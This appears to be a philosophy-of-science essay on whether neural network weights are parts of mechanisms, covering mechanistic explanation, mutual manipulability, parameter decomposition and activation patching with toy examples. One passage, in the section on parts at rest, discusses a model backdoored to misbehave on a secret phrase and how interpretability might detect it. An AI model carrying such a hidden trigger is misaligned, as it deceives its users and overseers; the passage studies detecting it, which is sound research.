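If features are states of a network, its weights look like better candidates for entities. But nothing about the weights changes while the network answers a prompt, and mechanists say that the parts of a mechanism bring about change. This suggests an argument against counting weights as parts:

1. Every part of a mechanism engages in some activity.
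2. Activities produce change.
3. Weights do not change during a forward pass.
4. Therefore, weights are not parts of the mechanism at work in a forward pass.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 2 is about the change an activity produces, but premise 3 is about the change that weights undergo. If a weight component changes the activations and stays the same itself, all three premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument works only with the further premise that an entity can't engage in an activity without itself changing.

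*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) gives some support to the premise that the parts of a mechanism must change. Franklin-Hall's reconstruction of the mechanists' view requires a model to describe organized parts "that change through time according to dynamic principles". Read strictly, this excludes weights. But it is a critic's summary of several accounts, and later in the paper the principles describe changes in the system. A network can meet that condition even if only its activations change.

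One of her examples also shows that changing isn't enough to make something relevant. When a neurotransmitter binds to a nerve cell, the membrane around the receptor might vibrate slightly, with no effect on anything that happens later. A model that replaced a real step with this vibration would describe parts that change but still be wrong about how the cell works.

Machamer and colleagues don't require a mechanism's entities to change, and they object to describing a mechanism only in terms of changes in its entities' properties. In their example of the sodium channel, the charges that make the open pore selective for sodium stay the same while the ions pass through.

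Someone could also defend weights as parts by denying premise 3, but then whether a weight is a part would depend on the type of memory that holds it. Rabiza assumes that a network's structures are abstractions of something in the hardware, and hardware does change. Most AI chips keep a large model's weights in DRAM, where reading a bit drains the capacitor that holds it, and the chip immediately writes the bit back. In SRAM, another common type of memory, reading leaves the bit in place. If parts had to change, a weight would be a part while it was in DRAM and stop being one when the chip copied it to SRAM, even though this difference is irrelevant to explaining the model's answer.

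Saying that a weight component changes from idle to active doesn't help much either. When the input to the small two-by-two layer goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0), component A's reading goes from 0 to 1, but only because the input is different. In the same way, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, without anything happening to her.

### A lens, a resistor, a cam, a punched card and an enzyme

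Ordinary machines and cells contain many things that do their work while staying the same, or that return to the state they started in.

A camera lens bends light towards the sensor without changing shape. It is an entity by Machamer and colleagues' definition because it has the properties it needs for the activity of bending light, such as its curvature. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's terms, the lens is the active part and the light is the passive one. Glennan's later definition of interaction is harder to apply, because only the light changes. But a generalization about change can cover hypothetical changes. A more strongly curved lens would focus the light closer to the lens, and component A would write (4, 1) instead of (2, 1) if its 2 were a 4.

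A resistor limits the current in a circuit. At 5 volts, a 100-ohm resistor lets through 0.05 amperes, and at 10 volts it lets through 0.1. The resistance is the same both times, just as a weight stays the same when it multiplies different inputs. Some experimental chips store each weight as the conductance of a small device, apply the inputs as voltages and let the resulting currents add up. An engineer would count the resistor as a part of the circuit because its resistance helps determine how much current flows, and a mechanist has the same reason to do so. Resistors do warm up in use, but, as with the vibrating membrane, this change does not explain how the resistor limits the current.

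The cam, an irregularly shaped disc that pushes a rod up and down as it turns, is a less clear case. A defender of the argument from change could accept it as a part because it moves. Mechanists would readily call it an entity, since turning and pushing are both on Machamer and colleagues' list of activities. However, the rod follows its path because of the cam's outline, which does not change.

The punched cards of a Jacquard loom are the closest analogue to a network's weights. Before weaving each row, the loom presses a card against a set of needles. Where the card has a hole, the needle passes through and the loom lifts the threads attached to it. Where there is no hole, the card pushes the needle back and the threads stay down. The card comes out unaltered, and a different set of cards would make the same loom weave a different cloth.

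Whether a mechanist would call the card a part depends on what they want to explain. In an explanation of how this loom weaves roses, the card is an entity that blocks some needles and lets others through. But the cards look more like something the weaver supplies, like the thread, if the mechanist wants to explain how a Jacquard loom can weave any pattern. The same is true of weights. They are good candidates for parts of the mechanism behind one model's answers, but they are data in an explanation of how the chip works, since the chip would multiply any other numbers in the same way.

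Unlike the card, an enzyme changes briefly during a reaction. It binds to its substrate, may gain or lose electrons, and returns to its original state by the end. Machamer and colleagues count the docking of an enzyme with its substrate as an activity, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen would count the enzyme as the active part. Someone who thinks that parts must change can point to these brief changes, but an enzyme is a catalyst rather than a reactant because the changes do not last.

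### How staying the same can matter

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give a general account that fits these cases. They distinguish processes, in which things change, form or get used up, from constraints, which act on a process and come through it unaffected. For them, something is a constraint on a process at a particular time scale if it meets two conditions:

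- The process goes differently under its influence than it would without it.
- The aspects of it that make this difference stay the same, at that time scale, while the process runs.

Blood vessels are an example. They carry oxygen close to every cell, and their structure doesn't change in the time this takes. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse. Messenger RNA is another example, because ribosomes follow its sequence to build a protein without using up the RNA. Montévil and Mossio add that constraints can have their effects because they are conserved.

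Component A meets both conditions for one forward pass. On the input (1, 0), the layer's output is (2, 1) with A and (0, 0) without it, and the pass leaves A's two directions unchanged. Conservation matters here too, because if the weights drifted while a network processed a long document, the network would respond differently to the same words on the first and last pages, even when the context called for the same response.

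This answers the argument from change, because it shows how a thing can make a causal difference to a process without changing. But not every constraint is a part. An inclined plane constrains a ball that rolls down it but isn't part of the ball. This isn't a problem for weights, which are inside the network, but researchers still have to show that a particular component contributes to the phenomenon they are explaining.

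The argument may also reflect a worry that weights don't do any work. A heart muscle drives the blood, whereas the energy for a network's multiplications comes from the power supply. Montévil and Mossio's treatment of the heart suggests a reply. In their view, the conversion of the muscle cells' chemical energy into the blood's motion is a process, and the constraint is the heart's architecture, including the contracting fibers, the shape of the chambers and the tissue that conducts electrical signals. This architecture directs the energy without supplying any. If only suppliers of energy could be parts, we would have to leave the shape of the chambers out of the explanation of how a heart pumps, and the lens out of the explanation of how a camera forms an image.

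### Weights as organization

Someone who gives up the argument from change can still deny that weights are entities. They could, for example, say that weights belong to the mechanism's organization, like the wiring between nerve cells. Weights would still be important, since mechanists think that organization is essential to a mechanism, but the entities would have to be something else.

The order of a network's layers is clearly organization, and so is the fact that each layer's output goes to the next. These are part of the architecture, and training doesn't change them. The values of the weights are different, because training does change them. Component A also has properties of its own, its reading and writing directions, and researchers can delete or edit a component without changing the arrangement of the layers. Even wiring consists of entities. A copper wire is a thing with a resistance,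 and the fibers that connect nerve cells are parts of the brain.

The larger difficulty is identifying the entities that the weights are supposed to organize. The usual answer is features, but if features are states, a mechanism made of features and connections would have states and organization but no entities.

Neurons are a better answer. They are lasting units of the network, and some researchers already use them as the nodes of circuits. But two neurons in the same layer of an ordinary MLP differ only in their incoming and outgoing weights and any biases. If someone swapped all of these between them, the network would compute exactly what it did before, with each neuron in the other's role. So the weights are at least among the properties that make a neuron the neuron it is, as charges are among the properties of a sodium channel's gate.

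On this version of the view, weights are properties of entities and also connect them, which seems right for a neuron with a clear role of its own. This is less convincing for a weight component that reads from or writes to hundreds of neurons, because the component is not a property of any one neuron. Its working as a unit would be a fact about the group. A mechanist could treat the group as a larger entity, but the component would determine which neurons belong to it.

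### Weights as background conditions

One could also compare weights to the oxygen in a room where someone lights a match. Skow (2019), in *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect*, uses this case to ask what makes striking the match a cause of the flame and the presence of oxygen only a background condition. The comparison is tempting because the weights, like the oxygen, are there every time, while the prompt is new.

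But the oxygen explains little about this particular flame, because it supports nearly every fire in the same way. Weight components are much more selective. For example, deleting the components specific to the memorized "numpy" line did not affect the "pandas" line. A network's counterparts to oxygen are the chip's electricity and cooling. Every answer needs them, so they don't explain why the model gives one answer rather than another.

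Machamer and colleagues make roughly this distinction for the nerve cell. They say scientists usually leave temperature and acidity to an implicit "other things being equal" clause, whereas the locations and charges of the channel's components are crucial for showing what happens next. The distinction isn't sharp, since they also list charge distributions among the enabling conditions.

A component that a network needs on almost every input, like the two that make up the toy network's identity matrix, is harder to distinguish from a background condition. But something can be needed all the time and still be part of a mechanism, as the heart is in circulation.

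A defender can reply that which factor counts as the cause depends on who is asking. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that is normally kept free of oxygen, investigators will blame the oxygen that leaked in. A user who compares two prompts to the same model will explain the different answers by the prompts, while a developer who gives the same prompt to two versions of a model will explain them by the weights. This is a good reason not to call the weights *the* cause of an answer, but not a reason to exclude them from the parts. A car's brakes are parts of the car even when someone explains why it accelerated without mentioning them.

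### Weights as structuring causes

The third option fits networks best. In 1988, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes, which make something happen now, from structuring causes, which explain why a trigger has the effect it has. A drop in room temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the furnace. The thermostat's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why the drop turns on the furnace rather than opening the garage door. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) applies the distinction to a computer, which is closer to a neural network. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are structuring causes.

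On this account, a prompt triggers the model's answer, and the weights are the reason that this prompt leads to this answer. If the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", the three words start the computation, and it ends in a pronoun rather than, say, a city's name because of the weights.

Even if all this is true, weights can still be parts of the mechanism, because Dretske's structuring causes are of two kinds. A thermostat's wiring is one kind, and the electrician who installed it is the other. The electrician's work is finished before the thermostat is used, but the wiring is inside the thermostat and carries the current. Weights are like the wiring. Training is like the electrician, since it explains how the weights got their values and is over before anyone uses the model.

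*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a common objection to Dretske, who wanted to show how the meaning of a belief can help explain what a person does. Critics replied that his theory explained only why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, not what the meaning contributes on each particular occasion. Someone could similarly object that weights might explain why prompts of a certain type lead to answers of a certain type, but play no role of their own in any single answer.

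The objection is more serious for meanings than for weights. For Dretske, what a state means depends partly on the history that gave it its function, and it is hard to see how that history could have any effect at the moment someone acts. Weights are present during the forward pass, which multiplies activations by them, so researchers can state what a component contributes on a single occasion. On the input (1, 0), A writes (2, 1), and on (2, 0) it would write (4, 2).

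Weights can therefore be both structuring causes and parts. The term "structuring cause" describes how weights differ from the prompt, and it helps explain why people who compare one model's answers to many prompts rarely think of weights as causes.

### Answering a prompt and learning to answer it

The third premise is true only of a forward pass. Weights change during training, and they look inert largely because they are considered only while they are fixed. Answering a prompt and learning are different phenomena, and mechanists identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it is responsible for.

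Suppose that the small layer, whose matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), receives (1, 0) during training. Its output is (2, 1), but the correct output would have been (3, 1). One step of learning then works as follows:

1. The squared error is (2 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 1.
2. The gradient gives the effect of each weight on this error. For the 2 in the upper left corner it is 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2, so increasing this weight would reduce the error. For the other three weights it is 0.
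3. The training procedure moves each weight a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the 2 becomes 2 − 0.1 × (−2) = 2.2.

The rows are now (2.2, 0) and (1, 3). Component A now writes (2.2, 1) instead of (2, 1), and component B is unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest interpreting the training of real models in the same way, with each update strengthening, weakening or modifying existing components or creating new ones. They also propose decomposing only the change that further training makes to a finished model's weights. They haven't tried either idea yet, but if it worked, researchers could see what a training step teaches a model.

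A is a constraint on how the layer transforms its input in the forward pass, and the update changes A. Montévil and Mossio describe the same combination in cells. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, and it is also the product of another process, in which ribosomes assemble it by following the sequence in messenger RNA. The same thing can have both roles because it is a constraint only relative to a particular process and time scale. Blood vessels, for example, are fixed in the time it takes blood to circulate, but over longer periods the body grows new ones.

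Machamer and colleagues also allow for this. They note that a mechanism's set-up conditions may result from earlier processes, which scientists set aside by treating the conditions as a static starting point. Someone explaining a network's answer treats the trained weights the same way.

The two roles alternate during training. The weights stay fixed while the network computes its output and while the training procedure works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, and the update then changes them. In a network with several layers, the backward computation also uses the weights, because the effect of an early weight on the error depends on the later weights its output passes through. So the weights at one step help to produce the weights at the next, whereas a thermostat's wiring plays no part in its own installation. Rabiza accordingly describes neurons, connections and other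 entities as engaging in activities during training, including the backward computation and the reduction of the error.

The same component can therefore be a part of the mechanism for answering and both a part and a product of the mechanism for learning. The argument from change oddly implies that a component is not a part of the mechanism while it helps to produce an output, but becomes one when training later alters it. The division between what is fixed and what varies is less clear than this suggests, because attention patterns vary with the input but work somewhat like weights.

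### Parts at rest

Most components do nothing important on most inputs. If a part is an entity whose activity contributes to the phenomenon, it isn't obvious whether these components count as parts on those inputs.

Franklin-Hall's summary of mechanistic explanation distinguishes a system's capacities from particular events. A mechanistic model explains a capacity directly, and it explains an event when combined with the initial conditions. An airbag is part of how a car protects its passengers, though it doesn't help explain how they survived an uneventful drive. Likewise, a component that responds to emoticons is part of the mechanism for the model's capacity to continue text, but it isn't part of what produced an answer about princesses. If no input could make a component matter, it would be an entity in the network but not part of any mechanism for processing inputs. Some weights may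 be like this, for example if they read directions that were never useful in training and that no text can produce.

This gives weights an advantage over activations. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave badly whenever it sees a secret phrase, and researchers who don't know the phrase record the model's activations on a million ordinary texts. If the phrase has its own feature, that feature is never active in the recordings, so a sparse autoencoder trained on them has no examples from which to learn it. But the weights that respond to the phrase are in the model whether or not the phrase appears.

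It doesn't follow that parameter decomposition would find them. Researchers also train these methods on a sample of inputs, and the sample can leave the division into components open. Suppose the small layer only ever receives (1, 0) and multiples of it. The correct split is into A, which reads (1, 0), and B, which reads (0, 1) and is never needed. But another split works equally well on this sample:

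- Component G reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 1). As a matrix it has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1).
- Component H reads (0, 1) and writes (−2, 2). As a matrix it has the rows (0, −2) and (0, 2).

G and H add up to the layer's matrix, so the decomposition accounts for every weight, but it fails to find B. On (1, 0), G alone produces the correct output and H has a reading of 0, so a method can shrink or delete H without changing the output. Neither random nor adversarial deletion would reveal a problem on this sample. But on (0, 1), G writes (2, 1) and H writes (−2, 2), so both are needed to produce (0, 3), which B could have produced alone.

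When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their small language model, about three quarters of the available components were unused on the text they tested. Most of these are probably spare capacity rather than parts that were inactive on that text, because the number of components in use depends little on the number available. However, the cutoff for counting a component as used was an average causal importance of one in a million, so a component that was essential at one position in every two million would count as unused.

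Rarely used weights could also be in the leftover, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The method treats the leftover as unneeded, but when Bushnaq and colleagues removed it and kept all the components fully switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.72. The increase is small, but the original model had reached an error of 2.72 after about 82% of its training, so the leftover evidently still affects predictions on ordinary text.

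Parameter decomposition still has one advantage, which is that the components and the leftover must together account for all the weights. Whatever responds to the secret phrase must therefore be among them, even if it is mixed with other things. Researchers could examine the directions that unused components read and look for inputs that would activate them, which they can't do with recorded activations. Cao and colleagues' method lacks this advantage because its components don't have to add up to the weights, and weights that the training text never exercises may not appear in them.

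## What interventions on weights and on activations show

Finding a component in a model's weights doesn't show that it contributes to the model's answers. To test this, researchers change the component and see what happens to the output, much as physiologists block an ion channel or stimulate a nerve. Philosophers of science have tried to specify which experiments of this kind are enough to show that something is part of a mechanism.

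### Mutual manipulability

The best-known proposal comes from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Suppose that X is inside a system S. For Craver, X's activity is constitutively relevant to what S does if both of these hold:

- Changing X's activity changes what S does (the bottom-up half).
- Changing what S does changes X's activity (the top-down half).

Craver called this mutual manipulability. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates it with a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. If a researcher removes a certain touch neuron, the worm no longer backs away, and if the researcher makes an intact worm back away by tapping it, the neuron fires. Under Craver's test, something that fails both conditions is irrelevant, but the test doesn't settle whether something that meets only one is relevant.

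By itself, the top-down half would count too many things as parts of the mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. Similarly, blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them from performing it, so Craver excluded blood flow from the mechanism.

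Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that nobody can carry out the top-down half properly. Craver wanted the changes to be ideal interventions, as the philosopher James Woodward defines them. An ideal intervention on one thing, made to test its effect on another, may reach the second only by way of the first. The objection then runs as follows:

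1. What a whole does can't change unless the activity of at least one of its parts changes too.
2. Anything that changes what the whole does therefore also changes what a part does.
3. The whole doesn't cause this change in the part, because the part's activity is included in the whole's.
4. The intervention must therefore reach the part along a separate path, as a common cause of both changes.
5. An ideal intervention may not do this.

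Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch causes both the folding and a release of potassium ions in certain cells. The touch can't change the folding first and the ions afterwards, because the release is part of how the leaves fold. Philosophers call an intervention that changes two things at once fat-handed. If every top-down intervention is fat-handed, Craver's test, read strictly, implies that no mechanism has any parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest treating fat-handedness as evidence. When a part and a whole are mutually manipulable and interventions on the whole are fat-handed, they think the best explanation is that the part's activity helps make up the whole's activity.

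Their first premise is true of neural networks. A model can't process "The princess lost" differently unless some of its weights or activations differ.

### From input to output

Craver and colleagues reply that researchers who perform top-down experiments don't intervene on the whole. They change its input. Drawing on Harinen (2018), in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, they treat the phenomenon as a process that leads from an input, such as the tap, to an output, such as the worm's retreat. Three experiments then show that an entity's activity belongs to this process:

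- **Blocking.** Researchers supply the input but prevent the activity, and the output changes or doesn't occur.
- **Stimulating.** Researchers produce the activity directly, and the output occurs.
- **Activating.** Researchers supply the input, and the activity occurs along with the output.

The activity must also be of the same kind and in the same range in all three, a requirement that Craver and colleagues call matching. For example, tapping the worm makes the neuron fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill the neuron, but tapping the worm cannot kill it. An activity that passes all the tests is constitutively relevant, but an activity can be relevant without passing them all. On their account, an activity is relevant because of its causal betweenness, which means that the input helps to produce the activity and the activity helps to produce the output.

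In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) find a gap in these tests. An activity might respond to the input only in some circumstances and affect the output only in others. Each experiment could then succeed in its own circumstances, with matching values, even though the input never affects the output through the activity. For a language model, researchers should therefore run all three experiments on the same text. A component hasn't yet passed if it responds to a word in one sentence but affects the output in a different one.

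### Testing a weight and testing a component

In the small layer whose matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), changing the upper-left weight changes the output, but changing the input leaves that weight at 2. The weight's value therefore fails the top-down half of Craver's test and the activating experiment of the revised test.

Component A, which reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), does better if researchers test its response to the input:

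- **Blocking.** On (1, 1), deleting A changes the output from (2, 4) to (0, 3).
- **Stimulating.** On (0, 1), A's reading is 0 and the output is (0, 3). Adding (2, 1), which is what A would write if its reading were 1, gives (2, 4), the output for (1, 1).
- **Activating.** Changing the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1) raises A's reading from 0 to 1.

The reading is 0 or 1 throughout, so the values match. In real models, researchers rarely stimulate components, though they often block them. Vigouroux and Sharkey came closest to stimulation when they made a model write "pd" on a line about numpy by swapping the writing directions of two components.

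Passing with its response is enough for A, because both tests concern an entity's activity. The worm's neuron passes because the tap changes its firing, and it doesn't have to become a different neuron. Pointing out that the weight's value doesn't pass only repeats, in experimental terms, the argument that unchanging things can't be parts.

Craver and colleagues even accept some parts that have no activity to test. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that connects the two pedal arms. Without the bracket the bicycle wouldn't move, but pedaling doesn't change it, and no change to its shape would drive the bicycle along a flat road. They still count it as part of the drive train, and add that every mechanism relies on such stable structures.

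Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket isn't causally between the pedaling and the movement, because the pedaling has no effect on it. They see it as a standing condition, like the oxygen a fire needs. If standing conditions can be parts, then gravity and a moderate temperature are parts of the mechanism too. The natural remedy is to admit only standing conditions inside the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues had dropped the requirement that a phenomenon belong to a definite system. This is less of a problem for a network, since the weights are clearly inside it and the power supply isn't. However, the remedy would admit every weight that affects the output, and researchers would still need to test responses to learn how the weights divide into components.

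Baumgartner and Casini also point out that tapping a worm doesn't change how it responds to taps. Changing that would require rewiring its nervous system. The equivalent for a network is further training, which changes the weights. So a weight's value can pass the top-down half of the test if the phenomenon is a model's general tendency to complete "The princess lost" with "her", rather than a single run. But passing would mean little, because training can also change weights that have nothing to do with that behavior.

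A more serious doubt is whether A is what passed the tests. A's reading is a number calculated from the incoming activations, so someone who thinks that features are the parts could say that the experiments tested a feature along (1, 0) and that A only connects that feature to the next layer.

### Why one deletion can't decide between them

Suppose a layer has the weight matrix W and the input x, so its output is y = Wx. One of the layer's components is the matrix uvᵀ, which reads the direction v and writes the direction u.

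1. Deleting the component changes the matrix to W − uvᵀ.
2. The new output is (W − uvᵀ)x = Wx − u(vᵀx).
3. Since vᵀx is the component's reading, v·x, the new output is y − (v·x)u.

Subtracting (v·x)u from the layer's output, with the weights unchanged, gives exactly the same result as deleting the component from the weights, so the rest of the run is also the same. On the input (1, 1), for example, A's reading is 1 and its output is (2, 1). Deleting A leaves B's output, (0, 3), and subtracting (2, 1) from the layer's full output, (2, 4), also gives (0, 3). Shrinking a component to a fraction m of its strength is the same as subtracting (1 − m)(v·x)u. The equivalence still holds when researchers delete components in several layers at once, as long as they calculate each subtraction from the activations in the altered run.

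A single deletion on a single input therefore can't show whether the lasting component or the momentary pattern is the part of the mechanism. The same is true of the deletions VPD uses in training. Bushnaq and colleagues let the strength of each component vary from one position in a text to the next, which no fixed set of weights could do. Every such change is equally a change to the activations. Two constraints tie the method to the weights. Each component must have the same v and u at every position, and the components and the leftover must add up to the original matrix.

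The equivalence concerns what a component writes. Removing a feature from the layer's input is a different experiment, because several components may read that feature. The same matrix can also be split into C, which reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0), and D, which reads (1, 3) and writes (0, 1). On the input (1, 0), deleting C leaves D's output of (0, 1). Removing the feature along (1, 0) instead gives both components a zero input, so the output is (0, 0). Removing the feature therefore tests every component that reads it, not just C. With the split into A and B, deleting A and removing the feature give the same output, because only A reads (1, 0).

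### The same input at two positions

Editing weights and editing activations have different effects when a model processes more than one position. Suppose the layer receives (1, 1) at each of two positions in a text.

| Intervention | Output at first position | Output at second position |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Delete A from the weights | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Subtract (2, 1) at the first position | (0, 3) | (2, 4) |

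No edit to this layer's weights could produce the last row, because a matrix always gives the same output for the same input. A researcher can imitate the deletion of A by subtracting (2, 1) from the output at both positions. But if a third position has the input (3, 1), the layer's output there is (6, 6). Deleting A changes this to (0, 3), whereas subtracting (2, 1) gives (4, 5). To imitate the deletion on every input, the researcher has to multiply (2, 1) by the input's component along (1, 0) and subtract the result. This rule describes A, because it contains A's reading and writing directions.

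Physiologists face a similar choice between silencing a neuron briefly and removing it. Silencing it shows what the neuron contributed on one occasion, while removing it affects every occasion on which it would have fired. Craver and colleagues define causal betweenness for particular events and leave types of event for later work. An activation edit at one position fits their definition directly. A weight edit tests the more general claim that a component does the same job wherever it responds, so it can go wrong in more places. Cao and colleagues' edits passed this more demanding test only in part, because most of the change they produced was in features other than the intended ones.

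### Deleting components together and separately

Researchers usually want to know which of a model's many components it needs. Testing this by deleting all the others at once can give the wrong answer when components cancel each other.

Consider a layer that turns two numbers into one, with the weights (10, 5). On a first text its input is (1, 0) and its output is 10. On a second text its input is (0, 1) and its output is 5. Suppose that a method splits the weights into three components, each of which simply passes on its reading:

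- Component J reads (10, 0).
- Component K reads (5, 5).
- Component L reads (−5, 0).

On the first text, J contributes 10, K contributes 5 and L contributes −5. The output depends on which components researchers delete:

| Deleted on the first text | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| K and L | 10 |
| K only | 5 |
| L only | 15 |

Deleting K and L together doesn't change the output on the first text, which suggests that J alone explains it. K alone explains the output on the second text, because J and L contribute 0 there. Each explanation works by itself, but keeping both J and K to explain both texts gives the correct output on the second, 5, and the wrong output on the first, 15.

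Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations of single texts to add up to an explanation of the whole model, so they require that the model tolerate the removal of any combination of unneeded components. By this standard, the first text needs J, K and L. A split into one component that reads (10, 0) and another that reads (0, 5) needs only one component for each text, so the stricter requirement favors this split, in which nothing cancels.

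Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Craver and colleagues note that either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one usually has no visible effect, even though both are parts of the mechanism. If either of two components in a model is enough, VPD's requirement allows the method to count one as needed and the other as unneeded, because the model tolerates any change to the second while the first is intact. An importance of 0 therefore means only that the model can do without a component as long as it keeps the needed ones, not that the component did nothing.

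Bushnaq and colleagues deleted two MLP components, separately and together, from their model, which predicts a closing bracket after the text "<u,v" with a probability of 0.547. Deleting one component lowered this to 0.158, deleting the other to 0.243, and deleting both to 0.046. The two separate drops add up to about 0.69, which is more than the whole original probability, so it makes no sense to assign each component its own share of the prediction. The drops overlap partly because the earlier component also feeds into components that activate the later one.

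They also found a case where the obvious test of whether components matter, deleting them and checking whether the prediction changes, fails badly. They had narrowed the model down to 158 components that matter for this prediction, five of which write the output of an attention layer. When they ran the model on the 158 alone and deleted these five, the probability of the bracket stayed at almost 1. But deleting the attention layer's components from the complete model lowered the probability to 0.015.

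### How well VPD's components hold up

The simplest check on a decomposition is to run the model with only the components that the decomposition identifies as needed and see how well it still predicts text. For each altered version of the model, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the prediction error and worked out how far into training the original model had reached the same error. None of the altered versions includes the leftover.

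| Version of the model | Prediction error | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded components shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each component's strength set to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
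| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The errors look close, but language models improve quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small increase in error undoes much of the training. Sparse autoencoders don't clearly do better. Inserting one into a single layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance to a level that would take about 10% of its training compute to reach, but GPT-4 differs too much from the other model for a close comparison.

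The model's supposedly unneeded components evidently affect its predictions. The model predicts better when they are randomly shrunk, to half strength on average, than when they are removed entirely. If they had no effect, the error would be the same in both cases.

A harsher check is to search for the most damaging way to shrink the unneeded components. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, which is 0 if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

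Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness might not be desirable. In a network with many overlapping components, a search can exploit faint interference that would rarely matter otherwise. It can also shrink one rank-one component and leave another intact when the two belong together. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the deletions researchers are likely to perform. That is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but whether something is part of a mechanism shouldn't depend on which experiments people have planned. The matching requirement doesn't exclude the damaging combinations either, because each component stays between zero and its ordinary strength. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the inactive components are somewhat involved in the output, so whether a component is needed is a matter of degree.

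In their analysis of "The princess lost", whether a set of components is enough depends on the test. If the components only have to produce "her" by themselves, six are enough. These six give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model, and they also work for "The lady lost". But when a search finds a damaging way to shrink the other components, the probability falls below 0.0005. With the larger set of 150 components, the same kind of search lowers it only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words. A set of components can therefore be enough to produce an output and still be a small fraction of the mechanism that normally produces it.

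### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Stimulating experiments have a pitfall of their own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described for activation patching. In this technique, researchers run a model on one text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store some of its activations. They then insert these into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activations appear to carry the landmark's location. Researchers can also replace only the amount that lies along one direction v, of length 1:

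patched activation = a₂ + (v·a₁ − v·a₂)v

Here a₁ is the activation from the first text and a₂ the activation from the second.

Makelov and colleagues showed how patching activations can mislead, using a tiny network that copies a number. It turns the input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds up the results, so the output is x. Only the third hidden number carries the signal. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, although the patch didn't change the third number. The patch works because its direction combines the first number, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which is normally always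 0 but affects the output when the patch changes it.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, even though earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They called such results an interpretability illusion.

Edits to weights can mislead in the same way, so, as with the emoticon edit, success is weak evidence about what the original weights did. If someone changes the first output weight in the tiny network from 0 to 4, the output for x = 1 becomes 5, even though the old weight contributed nothing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit to the weights. They use this to explain why researchers can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

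In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by keeping only the part of it that the next weights read and checking whether the patch still worked. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third hidden number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of its direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, even the correct direction would be an illusion. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patches in MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They see the results as facts about how networks spread information over several neurons. Geiger is also an author of the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues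 (2024), which still uses the word "illusion".

Wu and colleagues are right that the test is too strict, but this doesn't make the misleading direction a part of the network. Patching along (0.71, −0.71, 0) instead gives an output of −3, and patching along both directions leaves the output at 1. One could therefore describe the network as having two parts that always cancel, like K and L. Makelov and colleagues consider such pairs possible in principle but implausible in nearly every MLP layer that a signal passes through.

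The matching requirement should exclude the misleading patch, but whether it does depends on how researchers describe the activity. The patch sets the second hidden number to 2, which doesn't match its normal value of 0 on every input. But if researchers instead measure the amount along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the patch meets the requirement, because it sets that amount to the value it normally has when x is 5. The test therefore works only if researchers already know which directions are candidates for parts. In the tiny network, they can tell this from the weights. The first layer writes (1, 0, 1) and the second reads (0, 2, 1), so the signal passes only through the third number, where both have a nonzero entry.

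## Attention patterns and context: activations that work like weights

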